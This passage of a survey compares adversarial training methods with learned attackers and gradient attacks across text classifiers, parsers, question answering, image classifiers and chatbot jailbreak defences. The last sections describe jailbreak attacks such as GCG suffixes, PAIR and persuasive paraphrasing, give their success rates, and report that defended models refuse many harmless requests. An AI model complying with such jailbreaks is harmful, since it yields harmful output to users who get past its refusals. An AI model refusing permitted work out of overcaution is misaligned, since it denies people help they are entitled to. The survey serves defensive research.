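Training with either learned attacker, GREATER or RADAR, gave far better protection than gradient training on embeddings. TAVAT, a gradient method, raised TextFooler's success rate from 72.3% to 94.0%. But CERT-ED, which uses no learned attacker, achieved almost all of GREATER's improvement against the five published attacks and beat RADAR in every column. GREATER's clearest advantage over CERT-ED was on the eleven other changes.

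These attacks altered only machine-written text, so a detector that labelled everything machine-written would have an attack success rate of zero. The comparison does not show how often each detector mislabelled human-written text. GREATER's near-zero rates on changes as different as typing errors and emoji could mean that its robustness generalises well, or that it tends to label text as machine-written.

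There is some evidence of such a bias when training data are scarce. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) retrained both detectors in several small-data settings. In the smallest setting on one dataset, GREATER had an accuracy of 53.9% and an F1 score of 65.9, while RADAR had 56.9% and 65.8. The F1 score reflects both missed machine texts and human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. On a balanced test, a detector that always answered "machine" would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 score of 66.7. Li and colleagues' detectors may not have had this problem, since their experiment was not restricted to a few examples.

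Duan and colleagues also found that, after training on little data, both detectors fell close to chance against an attack that rewrites text to sound more human. Their own method also updates an attacker and a detector in turn. The attacker is an off-the-shelf language model that rewrites each text after seeing two stored examples, the most human-looking and the most machine-looking. Training the attacker changes only the small network that ranks the stored texts, not the language model. Averaged over four attacks and all the small-data settings, the attack success rate against their detector was 10.04%, 3.66 points lower than against the best competing detector in each setting.

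Stronger attacks during training also made the detector more robust. After ordinary training, a paraphrasing attack succeeded 70.6% of the time. When Li and colleagues trained the detector against GREATER's attacker, the rate fell to 10.8% with the fewest queries allowed and to 3.5% with the most, so even the weakest attacker provided most of the protection.

Training on paraphrases can also help without a learned attacker. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) trained detectors on texts that a fixed program had paraphrased once, and the detectors remained accurate on texts paraphrased once or twice. Adding twice-paraphrased texts to the training data improved the detectors only slightly.

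### Attacks on the text or on its embeddings

VAT and TAVAT use gradients, but they also perturb embeddings instead of real words, and either could explain their poor results. Altinisik and colleagues help to separate the two. They trained BERT to classify film reviews with seven methods, none of which uses a learned attacker:

- Three make discrete attacks during training. A2T replaces its chosen words with synonyms. A second version takes its replacements from a language model. The third method, BERT-Attack, also uses a language model.
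- Two perturb the embeddings with a three-step gradient search. PGD training requires the right label for the perturbed review. Local distribution smoothness (LDS) training requires the same output as for the original review, whether or not that output is right.
- Two add altered reviews before training, without attacking the classifier. Back-translation translates each review into another language and back. SSMBA blanks out words and has a language model fill them in.

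The table gives the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks and the accuracy on unaltered reviews, both in percent. The short reviews come from the MR dataset and the long ones from IMDB.

| Training | Attack success, short reviews | Attack success, long reviews | Accuracy, short reviews | Accuracy, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
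| A2T with a language model | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 92.7 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 92.6 |
| PGD on embeddings | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 |
| LDS on embeddings | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 93.2 |
| SSMBA | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 93.5 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 |

Attacking the text during training made the classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary reviews. Perturbing the embeddings with PGD made the classifiers more accurate, but it hardly improved their average robustness on short reviews and reduced it on long ones. A2T also uses gradients, so gradients can help robustness when the attack consists of real words.

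Altinisik and colleagues conclude that attacks on the text are the most effective for robustness, but their results suggest that back-translation is at least as good. It was by far the most robust method on long reviews and within half a point of the best on short ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. They attribute its success on long reviews to the greater variety of altered texts it can produce from longer originals. Researchers who claim a benefit from a learned attacker should therefore also test ordinary paraphrases.

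PGD training protected against A2T better than training on A2T itself did, which the averages don't show. A2T's success rate on short reviews was 20.9% after PGD training and 27.6% after A2T training. On long reviews, the rates were 43.0% and 51.1%. But PGD training made the classifiers more vulnerable to TextFooler on both short and long reviews. The embedding perturbations had a maximum length of 0.003, which may be much shorter than the distance between a word and its usual replacements, so a larger limit might have given different results.

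PGD training also helped on unfamiliar text. Classifiers trained on short film reviews were 87.1% accurate on Yelp reviews after ordinary training, 88.2% after PGD training and 80.4% to 83.6% after training on text attacks. LDS training, which had raised accuracy on film reviews, lowered it to 81.8% on Yelp reviews.

Altinisik and colleagues think embedding perturbations improve accuracy by making individual neurons more specialised. In a separate task, they identified parts of speech from the ten most relevant neurons alone, with 34.2% accuracy after ordinary training, 35.3% after PGD training and 38.6% after LDS training. But LDS training, which affected neurons more, was less reliable than PGD training on ordinary reviews, so specialisation is at best a partial explanation.

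### Parsers and part-of-speech taggers

Attacks on parsers need another way to decide the right answer. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, so changing "am" to "fire" in "I am a writer" can change the correct output. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, let other parsers supply the new answer. Their attacker rewrites a whole sentence and learns by reinforcement. The main part of its reward is

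$$r=s(B,C)-s(A,B)-s(A,C)$$

where A is the output of the parser under attack, B and C are the outputs of two reference parsers, and s measures how closely two outputs agree. Suppose s is the share of words that two parsers link in the same way. If all three parsers agree completely, the reward is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If B and C agree completely but A matches them on only half the words, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Further rewards encourage fluent sentences that stay close to the original meaning.

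Han and colleagues compared this attacker with a one-step gradient attack that shifts the embeddings and then picks the nearest words. To measure errors automatically, they used only sentences on which both reference parsers agreed and treated the agreed parse as correct. People with a background in linguistics also checked 50 attacked sentences.

| Sentences | Wrong links, automatic | Wrong links, human check | Sentences with an error, automatic | Sentences with an error, human check |
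|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | – | 40.7% | – |
| Gradient attack | 6.5% | 10.8% | 71.7% | 64% |
| Learned attacker | 24.1% | 18.3% | 89.0% | 72% |

The learned attacker was stronger by both measures, but its lead in wrong links shrank from 17.6 points to 7.5 when people checked the results. The same reference parsers supplied the attacker's reward and scored its attacks, so a sentence on which both parsers made the same mistake could earn reward and count as a success. Using dissimilar parsers reduces this risk. When Han and colleagues used two copies of the same parser as references, the human check found only 13.6% wrong links.

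The gap between the two measures was even larger for part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The automatic measure found errors in 89.0% of the learned attacker's sentences and 71.6% of the gradient attack's. People found errors in 52% and 16%, respectively.

Han and colleagues finished training the attacker before using it to improve the parser, rather than training the two jointly. They added 2,000 of the attacker's sentences to the parser's training data and retrained the parser once. Accuracy on ordinary sentences rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding sentences from the gradient attack gave 95.54%, and adding ordinary news sentences, labelled by the two reference parsers, gave 95.51%, so almost half of the improvement needed no attack. Over five repeated runs, the learned attacker's sentences gave an average of 95.60% and the news sentences 95.52%, a small but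 statistically significant difference. Han and colleagues do not report repeated runs for the gradient attack, so the 0.09-point difference between the two attacks could be due to chance. For the tagger, adding 1,000 sentences from the learned attacker raised accuracy from 97.55% to 97.68%.

Retraining hardly changed the parser's robustness. In the human check, the share of wrong links fell from 18.3% to 17.0%, and the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence in the sample of 50. Han and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for the second change, but it is unreliable because it comes from resampling the same 50 sentences. They also do not report retraining the attacker against the new parser.

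### Noise that keeps the answer likely

A trained source of perturbations can improve a model without attacking it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, trained question-answering models together with a small network that adds noise to the embeddings. Both networks maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

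Here x is the question with its source passage, y is the answer and z is the noise, which multiplies the numbers in each embedding. The network is trained to raise the first term, the log-probability of the right answer, whereas an attacker would lower it. The second term penalises noise that differs too much from a fixed distribution p. Without it, the network could make the task easier by producing noise that barely varies. The model also trains on the unaltered questions.

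Lee and colleagues trained only on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested on five other datasets: new Wikipedia articles, news stories, biomedical texts, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They compared the learned noise with noise drawn directly from p and with a five-step gradient attack on the embeddings. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over the five new datasets, for three language models:

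| Training | BERT | ELECTRA-small | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Gradient attack | 65.3 | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| Fixed random noise | 65.9 | 61.4 | 61.6 |
| Learned noise | 66.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

The learned noise gave the best average for all three models, although it was trained to preserve the answer. For BERT, fixed random noise provided almost two-thirds of the gain from learned noise. The gradient attack helped two models slightly and hurt the third.

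The gradient attack may have done worse because it altered the meaning of the text. Lee and colleagues matched each perturbed embedding to a word in the vocabulary and found that the attack had changed about 20% of the words. The learned noise rarely changed any after the earliest part of training. In one example, the noise disturbed the words "professor jerome green", which looked like an answer, less than the rest of the text. Such details matter in question answering because changing a name in the passage can make the question unanswerable.

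These tests measure how well the models handle unfamiliar subjects and styles, not how well they resist deliberate attacks. PGD training on film reviews also improved accuracy on unfamiliar text, but it made the classifier more vulnerable to TextFooler. The gains from learned noise may therefore not carry over to attacks.

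## Image experiments that vary what the attacker can see

In the studies of text classifiers, the learned attacker and the gradient attack usually differed in several ways, such as which edits they could make and how often they were updated. Image experiments avoid most of these differences. Both kinds of attack can change each pixel value by up to ε, so they are limited to the same set of perturbations, and changes this small rarely alter the correct label. Researchers can therefore vary the information the attacker receives while holding almost everything else fixed.

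### Three attackers with different inputs

Jiang and colleagues trained a 34-layer image classifier jointly with each of three attackers. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in 10 categories, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. No pixel value could change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attackers were small networks with the same basic design but different inputs:

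- The image-only attacker receives the image x and outputs a perturbation.
- The one-gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at x.
- The two-gradient attacker outputs a perturbation δ₁ in the same way, then computes a new gradient at x + δ₁ and runs the network again.

The final perturbation of the two-gradient attacker is

$$\delta_2=\Pi\Big(\delta_1+g_\phi\big(x+\delta_1,\ \nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x+\delta_1),y)\big)\Big)$$

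where Π is the projection back to the allowed limit. This resembles two PGD steps, except that a trained network decides how to use each gradient.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier labelled correctly, on clean images and under PGD attacks of 20 and 100 steps:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | CIFAR-100, 100 steps |
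|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | 62.68 | 23.75 | 22.06 |
| Image-only attacker | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | – | – |
| One-gradient attacker | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 62.18 | 28.67 | 26.69 |
| Two-gradient attacker | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 60.95 | 31.03 | 29.75 |

Training against the image-only attacker gave almost no protection, with an accuracy of 0.01%, or one of the 10,000 test images. The two successful attackers still relied on gradients and learned how to use them.

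Against the classifier it had helped to train, the two-gradient attacker reduced accuracy to 52.71%, almost as low as the 52.12% that PGD reached with 100 gradients.

### Whether the missing label explains the failure

The image-only attacker received neither the gradient nor the label. The gradient carries information about the label because it is computed from a loss that depends on the right answer.

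Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier against an attack network that received the image and its label but no gradient. On CIFAR-10, at the smallest perturbation size, an attack network trained against the finished classifier caused errors on only 23.9% of images. A one-step gradient attack caused errors on 73.1%, only slightly below its 76.6% on an undefended classifier. The same gradient attack caused errors on 48.1% when they trained the classifier on one-step gradient attacks instead. Giving the attack network the label was therefore not enough to make it useful for training, at least on these photographs.

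The result was better on handwritten digits. At the smallest size, training against the attack network reduced errors under the one-step attack from 44.6% to 5.8%. But a one-step attack is a weak test, and Hamm and Mehra did not try an attack with more steps on these classifiers. Their attack network had only three layers of 300 units, so on colour photographs it may have lacked capacity as well as information.

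A likely reason for both failures is that an attacker without the gradient needs further training each time the classifier changes, so it lags behind the classifier's current weak points.

### A stronger gradient baseline

Jiang and colleagues' comparison with standard training is less reliable than their comparison between attackers. They took the CIFAR-10 baseline of 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues instead of training it themselves, so differences in the network or the training schedule could account for some of the gain. They trained the CIFAR-100 baseline themselves, so the 7.3-point gain there is better evidence.

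Even that baseline was probably weak. *LAS-AT* (2022) reports results for the same type of network after ordinary PGD training with early stopping, which keeps the version from before the network starts to overfit. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 55.08% on CIFAR-10 and 31.69% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are slightly higher than those for the two-gradient attacker, and accuracy on clean images was nearly the same.

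The comparison favours PGD on some tests, but not under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack with a different loss. Under that attack, the two-gradient attacker's classifier scored 57.07% on CIFAR-10, against 53.91% for early-stopped PGD, though the two studies may have configured the attack differently. Together, the results suggest that a learned attacker can match well-tuned gradient training, but do not establish that it does better.

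### Learning the update rule

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, made a more controlled comparison. They kept PGD's ten steps but replaced its fixed rule for changing the image with a small recurrent network. For each pixel value, the network takes the current gradient and ten numbers carried over from the previous step, and outputs the next change. It uses the same 120 parameters for every pixel value.

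The network has no constant terms, so if the gradient and memory are zero, it doesn't change the pixel. With constant terms, it could keep pushing an image away from the best perturbation after finding it. Training rewards a high loss at every step, which encourages the network to find strong perturbations quickly, and gives later steps more weight.

Xiong and Hsieh trained their own baselines with ten steps as well. They also tested the learned rule with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that requires the right answer on the clean image and a similar output on the perturbed one. The table gives each classifier's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they tried, in percent:

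| Classifier | PGD training | With learned rule | TRADES | TRADES with learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.28 | 95.51 | 95.50 | 95.80 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 40.75 | 42.89 | 45.95 | 47.23 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 45.13 | 45.98 | 52.68 | 54.11 |

The learned rule helped every time, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Switching the wide network from PGD training to TRADES, without any learned attacker, helped by 7.6 points.

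The learned rule's main advantage as an attack was speed. On the smaller network after ordinary PGD training, ten PGD steps reduced accuracy to 42.32%, and ten learned steps reduced it to 41.07%. But 100 PGD steps reduced it to 40.75% and 40 learned steps to 40.70%, so the learned rule was barely stronger than a long gradient search. This is expected when PGD is already close to the maximum, because no learned attacker can exceed that maximum.

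The attacker's search can also be improved without learning. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, Xiong and Hsieh chose the size of each PGD step by trying several and keeping one that raised the loss enough. Accuracy under PGD rose from 87.33% to 88.71%, a gain similar to those from the learned rule. They considered this method too slow for regular use because it needs many extra loss calculations.

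### Perturbations made from random noise

A later result seems to contradict the failure of the image-only attacker. In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) trained a generator that receives only random numbers, without access to the image, the label or the gradient with respect to the image. The resulting classifiers still appeared robust.

The generator is trained to push the classifier's internal representations of a batch of altered images as far as possible from those of the originals. The measure is optimal transport distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of representations into the other. The classifier is trained to label the altered images correctly and to keep this distance small. The table compares it with standard PGD training, again in percent correct:

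| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.25 | 45.91 | 45.29 | 46.54 |
| CIFAR-10, noise generator | 94.17 | 57.50 | 48.62 | 27.54 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 59.78 | 22.78 | 22.44 | 22.87 |
| CIFAR-100, noise generator | 76.32 | 48.16 | 45.79 | 38.25 |

On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained classifier's advantage disappears as the attacks get stronger. With 100 PGD steps instead of 20, it lost 8.9 points and the standard classifier lost only 0.6. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the noise-trained classifier was 19 points worse than the standard one. Its training may have made the gradient harder to follow without removing the damaging perturbations, so that longer or different searches still found them.

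The CIFAR-100 results held up better, with a lead of 15 points even under the Carlini–Wagner attack. But this lead may be due to the distance penalty in the classifier's loss rather than to the generator. Baytaş and Deb report that adding the penalty improved robustness significantly, and they argue that strong generated attacks are not sufficient without it. Jiang and colleagues' image-only attacker had no such penalty, so the two studies do not necessarily disagree about the attacker itself.

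### How the gains fared under AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a stronger test that has become standard. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can expose a classifier whose gradients are misleading. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them.

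One of these models was trained with L2L-DA, which Yunseok Jang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its attacker receives the image, the gradient and random noise. On handwritten digits, L2L-DA's reported accuracy was 94.61%, compared with 89.62% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Under AutoAttack, L2L-DA's accuracy was 87.99%, slightly below PGD training's 88.50%. On CIFAR-10, L2L-DA was behind PGD training in the reported figures and also under AutoAttack, where it scored 34.95% against 44.04%.

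AutoAttack also casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' strongest results. These came from a second experiment, in which they added a one-gradient attacker to adversarial interpolation, a method that perturbs each image using another image's internal features and adjusts the label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 67.84% to 79.20% under a 100-step PGD attack, and from 61.69% to 73.46% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack.

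Gains of 11 to 12 points would be remarkable, but the underlying method did poorly under AutoAttack, a stronger test. AutoAttack reduced the original interpolation model's accuracy from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions uses the ordinary loss and left accuracy at 71.40%. The other uses a different loss and targets particular wrong answers, and it reduced accuracy to 37.54%. A high score under ordinary PGD is therefore weak evidence that this kind of model is robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% under AutoAttack for the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues' 2020 result would nearly match that if it reflected real robustness.

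The three attackers in the main experiment, the learned update rule, and the noise generator all lack comparable AutoAttack results in their papers' main tests. The small gains from the learned update rule are plausible because the method follows PGD closely, but they are less well tested than the gains from LAS-AT.

LAS-AT trains a network to choose the perturbation limit, step size and number of steps of a PGD attack for each image. These choices have no useful gradient, so LAS-AT uses reinforcement learning. Unlike a pure attacker, which aims only to cause errors, the network earns a higher reward both when the attack raises the classifier's loss and when training on the result leaves the classifier more accurate on clean images and under a standard attack.

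The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for three kinds of gradient training. The last, AWP, also perturbs the classifier's parameters during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, fixed settings | CIFAR-10, learned settings | CIFAR-100, fixed settings | CIFAR-100, learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 51.69 | 53.58 | 27.86 | 29.03 |
| TRADES | 53.40 | 54.15 | 25.94 | 28.12 |
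| AWP | 53.90 | 55.52 | 28.86 | 30.77 |

These gains of 0.8 to 2.2 points are the best evidence that learning can improve gradient training on images. The network that chooses the settings receives only the image, like the attacker that failed badly for Jiang and colleagues. It succeeds because PGD then uses the gradient to compute the perturbation. The attack therefore has to use the gradient at some point, even if the learned network never receives it.

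Part of the gain may come from training on perturbations larger than those in the test, rather than from better solutions to the same inner problem. The tests used a perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, but the network could choose limits from 3 to 15 and moved towards larger ones as training went on.

### From pixels to tokens

The image results apply most directly to continuous attacks on embeddings, which, like image attacks, add small numerical changes within a fixed limit. PGD already searches small regions of embedding space reliably, so a learned update rule would probably improve on it by a point or two at most.

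Learned attackers can work on sequences. *GENADA* (2026) uses a learned generator to attack classifiers of time series, which are sequences of numerical measurements. The generator runs T times and adds a share of the allowed perturbation each time. Under certain assumptions, a theorem bounds how far the attack falls short of the best one. The bound depends on how closely the generator approximates the ideal perturbation and how much optimisation remains unfinished.

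Discrete tokens are a bigger obstacle because gradients predict the effects of word swaps much less accurately than those of tiny pixel changes, so gradients should help a text attacker less and testing real candidates should help it more. Paulus and colleagues' search, for example, worked well without the chatbot's gradients. The image-only attacker's failure suggests that an attacker needs current information about the model it is attacking, but does not show that every text attacker needs gradients, since output probabilities or the results of trial attacks could also provide that information.

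The failure is also a reason for caution about text attackers that receive only the text and its label or translation, such as MAG in translation and Xu and colleagues' attacker for reviews. Xu and colleagues' classifier resisted the learned attacker far better than it resisted TextFooler. Similarly, Hamm and Mehra's CIFAR-10 classifier resisted attack networks but not the one-step gradient attack.

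## Language models trained on gradient attacks and on searched attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get round this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply. To defend against jailbreaks, researchers first tried adversarial training on gradient attacks made of real tokens, then moved to attacks on embeddings, which take less compute. In 2026, training on a search attack also gave strong protection against prompt injection. None of these methods trains an attacker, so their results show how much robustness developers can get without one.

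### GCG inside the training loop

Someone attacking a chatbot usually takes a harmful request x and looks for a change δ that makes the model likely to give a particular harmful answer ŷ. The defender wants the model to give a safe reply y, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", to the same changed request.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built such an attack into training with a method called R2D2. Jain and colleagues had earlier trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, and had pointed out how expensive it would be to run an attack during training. R2D2 does run one. It appends a GCG suffix to each harmful request and saves computation by updating the suffixes only at intervals. Apart from a small difference in the second term, its loss is

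$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term falls as the safe reply becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful one becomes less likely. The third term keeps the model giving a normal answer y_u to an ordinary question x_u. Mazeika and colleagues found that the model could refuse everything without it.

*MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, tests the R2D2 model on 40 harmful requests. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but it succeeded on 85% of the requests against Zephyr-7B, a similar chatbot without the defence. But when a language model reworded the requests using persuasion techniques, 65% of them worked against R2D2. R2D2 also answered only 30% of a set of harmless questions phrased like the harmful requests.

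### Moving the attack to the embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 often refused harmless questions when they were put in the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. Earlier tests of usefulness had missed these refusals because they left out the template, although the safety tests included it.

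Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses a loss similar to R2D2's but replaces GCG with a gradient attack on the embeddings. The attack takes ten gradient steps and shifts the embedding of every token in the request by at most 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. A full R2D2 training run needs 299 times as much computation as a CAT run. Because the second term of CAT's loss has no lower bound, Xhonneux and colleagues limit how far training can lower it.

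CAT worked fairly well against real prompts, even though training on perturbed embeddings had given BERT little protection against word swaps. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tested CAT on six chatbots. On Vicuna-7B, it lowered the success rate of GCG from 84.6% to 12.6% and that of PAIR from 64.4% to 7.8%. PAIR is a search attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request after seeing the target's replies. The gains on Llama-2-7B were smaller, from 41.0% to 23.6% for GCG and from 24.2% to 13.4% for PAIR.

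CAT also made the chatbots less useful. Fu and Wang had a language model judge whether each chatbot's answers to ordinary instructions were better than an older model's. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% after CAT, and Vicuna's fell from 76.9% to 36.7%.

### Combining paraphrases with perturbations

*MixAT* takes a reworded request r(x) and perturbs its embeddings:

$$\hat x=r(x)+\delta,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

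The paraphrases draw on 40 persuasion strategies. The method perturbs a paraphrase in about half of the training batches. In the rest, it perturbs the original request, as CAT does. A variant called DualAT trains on paraphrases and perturbations separately instead of perturbing the paraphrases. Another variant adds GCG suffixes to a tenth of the examples.

The table gives results for Zephyr-7B in percent. "Any attack" is the share of the 40 requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The R2D2 model started from a different version of the same underlying model, so its row is less comparable with the others.

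| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

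Training on paraphrases alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, and CAT alone left it vulnerable to paraphrases. Combining the two removed most of both weaknesses. MixAT's lead over DualAT under "any attack" comes from only three of the 40 requests and could be chance. MixAT also refused far fewer harmless requests than DualAT did.

Updating the attacks as the model changed made the training more effective. When training used only attacks computed against the original model, the "any attack" rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The 12.5% differs from the table's 15.0% by one request.) Since no learned attacker was involved, this supports the suspicion that some of the gain in Xu and colleagues' study of review classifiers came from updating the attacks, regardless of how they were produced.

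Some of MixAT's protection may come from refusing more requests of every kind. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT lowered the "any attack" rate from 90% to 25%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 40%. Training on paraphrases alone left that share at 84.4% and the "any attack" rate at 70%.

### Why shifted embeddings can protect against real text

CAT trains on inputs that no user could type, yet it succeeds against typed prompts. Fu and Wang offer an explanation for a simplified transformer whose attention layer has no non-linear steps. The transformer is given N worked examples of a linear rule in its prompt and has to apply the rule to a new case. A matrix W turns each input into an embedding.

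During training, an attacker may shift each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last M inputs by up to ρ each, before W is applied. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this second attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches inputs in different directions. If they are 2 and 1, the part of the fraction that depends on σ and ε is 17/(1+ε⁴). It equals 17 without perturbations in training (ε = 0), 8.5 with ε = 1 and 1 with ε = 2. Larger shifts of the embeddings during training therefore give a better guarantee against changes to the inputs.

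The matrix connects the two kinds of attack because changing an input by ρ moves its embedding by at most ρ times the matrix's largest singular value. Training with large enough embedding shifts therefore covers every such change. In real text, however, an attacker has to replace one token with another, which often moves the embedding much further than CAT allows. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the possible error, and a lower bound might not fall with it.

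The formula suggests that W should stretch all directions by similar amounts. Fu and Wang add a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT and call the result ER-CAT. On Vicuna, ER-CAT raised the win rate from CAT's 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. ER-CAT also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and this change, rather than the penalty, could explain Vicuna's better answers. Changing the penalty's weight had no consistent effect, so these experiments give the theory little support.

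### Prompts outside the training set

A search close to each training request cannot find requests worded quite differently. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is why models still fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it. They distinguish between failing to find the worst perturbation of a training prompt and training on too few kinds of prompt. CAT mainly reduces the first error.

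Distributional adversarial training (DAT) generates new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given the reply. For each harmful reply, DAT samples 1,000 prompts and keeps the 16 that work best against the model being defended. It then runs CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

They prove that this reduces the coverage error if the generated prompts resemble real ones closely enough. Let η be the average total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the loss always lies between −B and B, the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real prompts by at most 2Bη. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. Nobody knows η for real jailbreaks, so we cannot use the theorem to determine how large the remaining gap is.

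The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours, in percent. "Any attack" also covers PAIR and repeated direct requests. The scores for harmless requests cannot be compared with those in *MixAT*, since even the undefended model scores only 66.0 here.

| Training | GCG | Random edits | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
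| No defence | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The diffusion prompts exposed a serious weakness in CAT and MixAT. But DAT's lead depends on its results against those prompts, which come from the same kind of generator as its training prompts. On GCG and PAIR, MixAT with GCG did slightly better than DAT. The main results don't include past-tense or translated requests, so they don't show whether DAT closes the gap for other unfamiliar wordings.

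The results do show that continuous attacks improve robustness when added to training on varied text. Random edits succeeded 88% of the time against a model trained on the diffusion prompts without CAT, and adding CAT reduced this to zero. The choice of prompts also mattered. The model resisted 78% of diffusion attacks when trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% when trained on the 16 least effective, at the same level of compliance with harmless requests.

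Developers can also leave the attacks alone and change how much each one counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss L with

$$s\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/s}\Big)$$

and adjust s during training. A small s gives most of the weight to the hardest examples. For two examples with losses of 0 and 2, the harder one gets 55% of the weight at s = 10 and 88% at s = 1.

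Zhang and colleagues also applied the new weighting to CAPO, the other continuous method from Xhonneux and colleagues. CAPO trains without ordinary questions because its loss compares the trained model with the original one. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version of CAT with the new weighting reduced the rate to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

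### A searched attack for every training example

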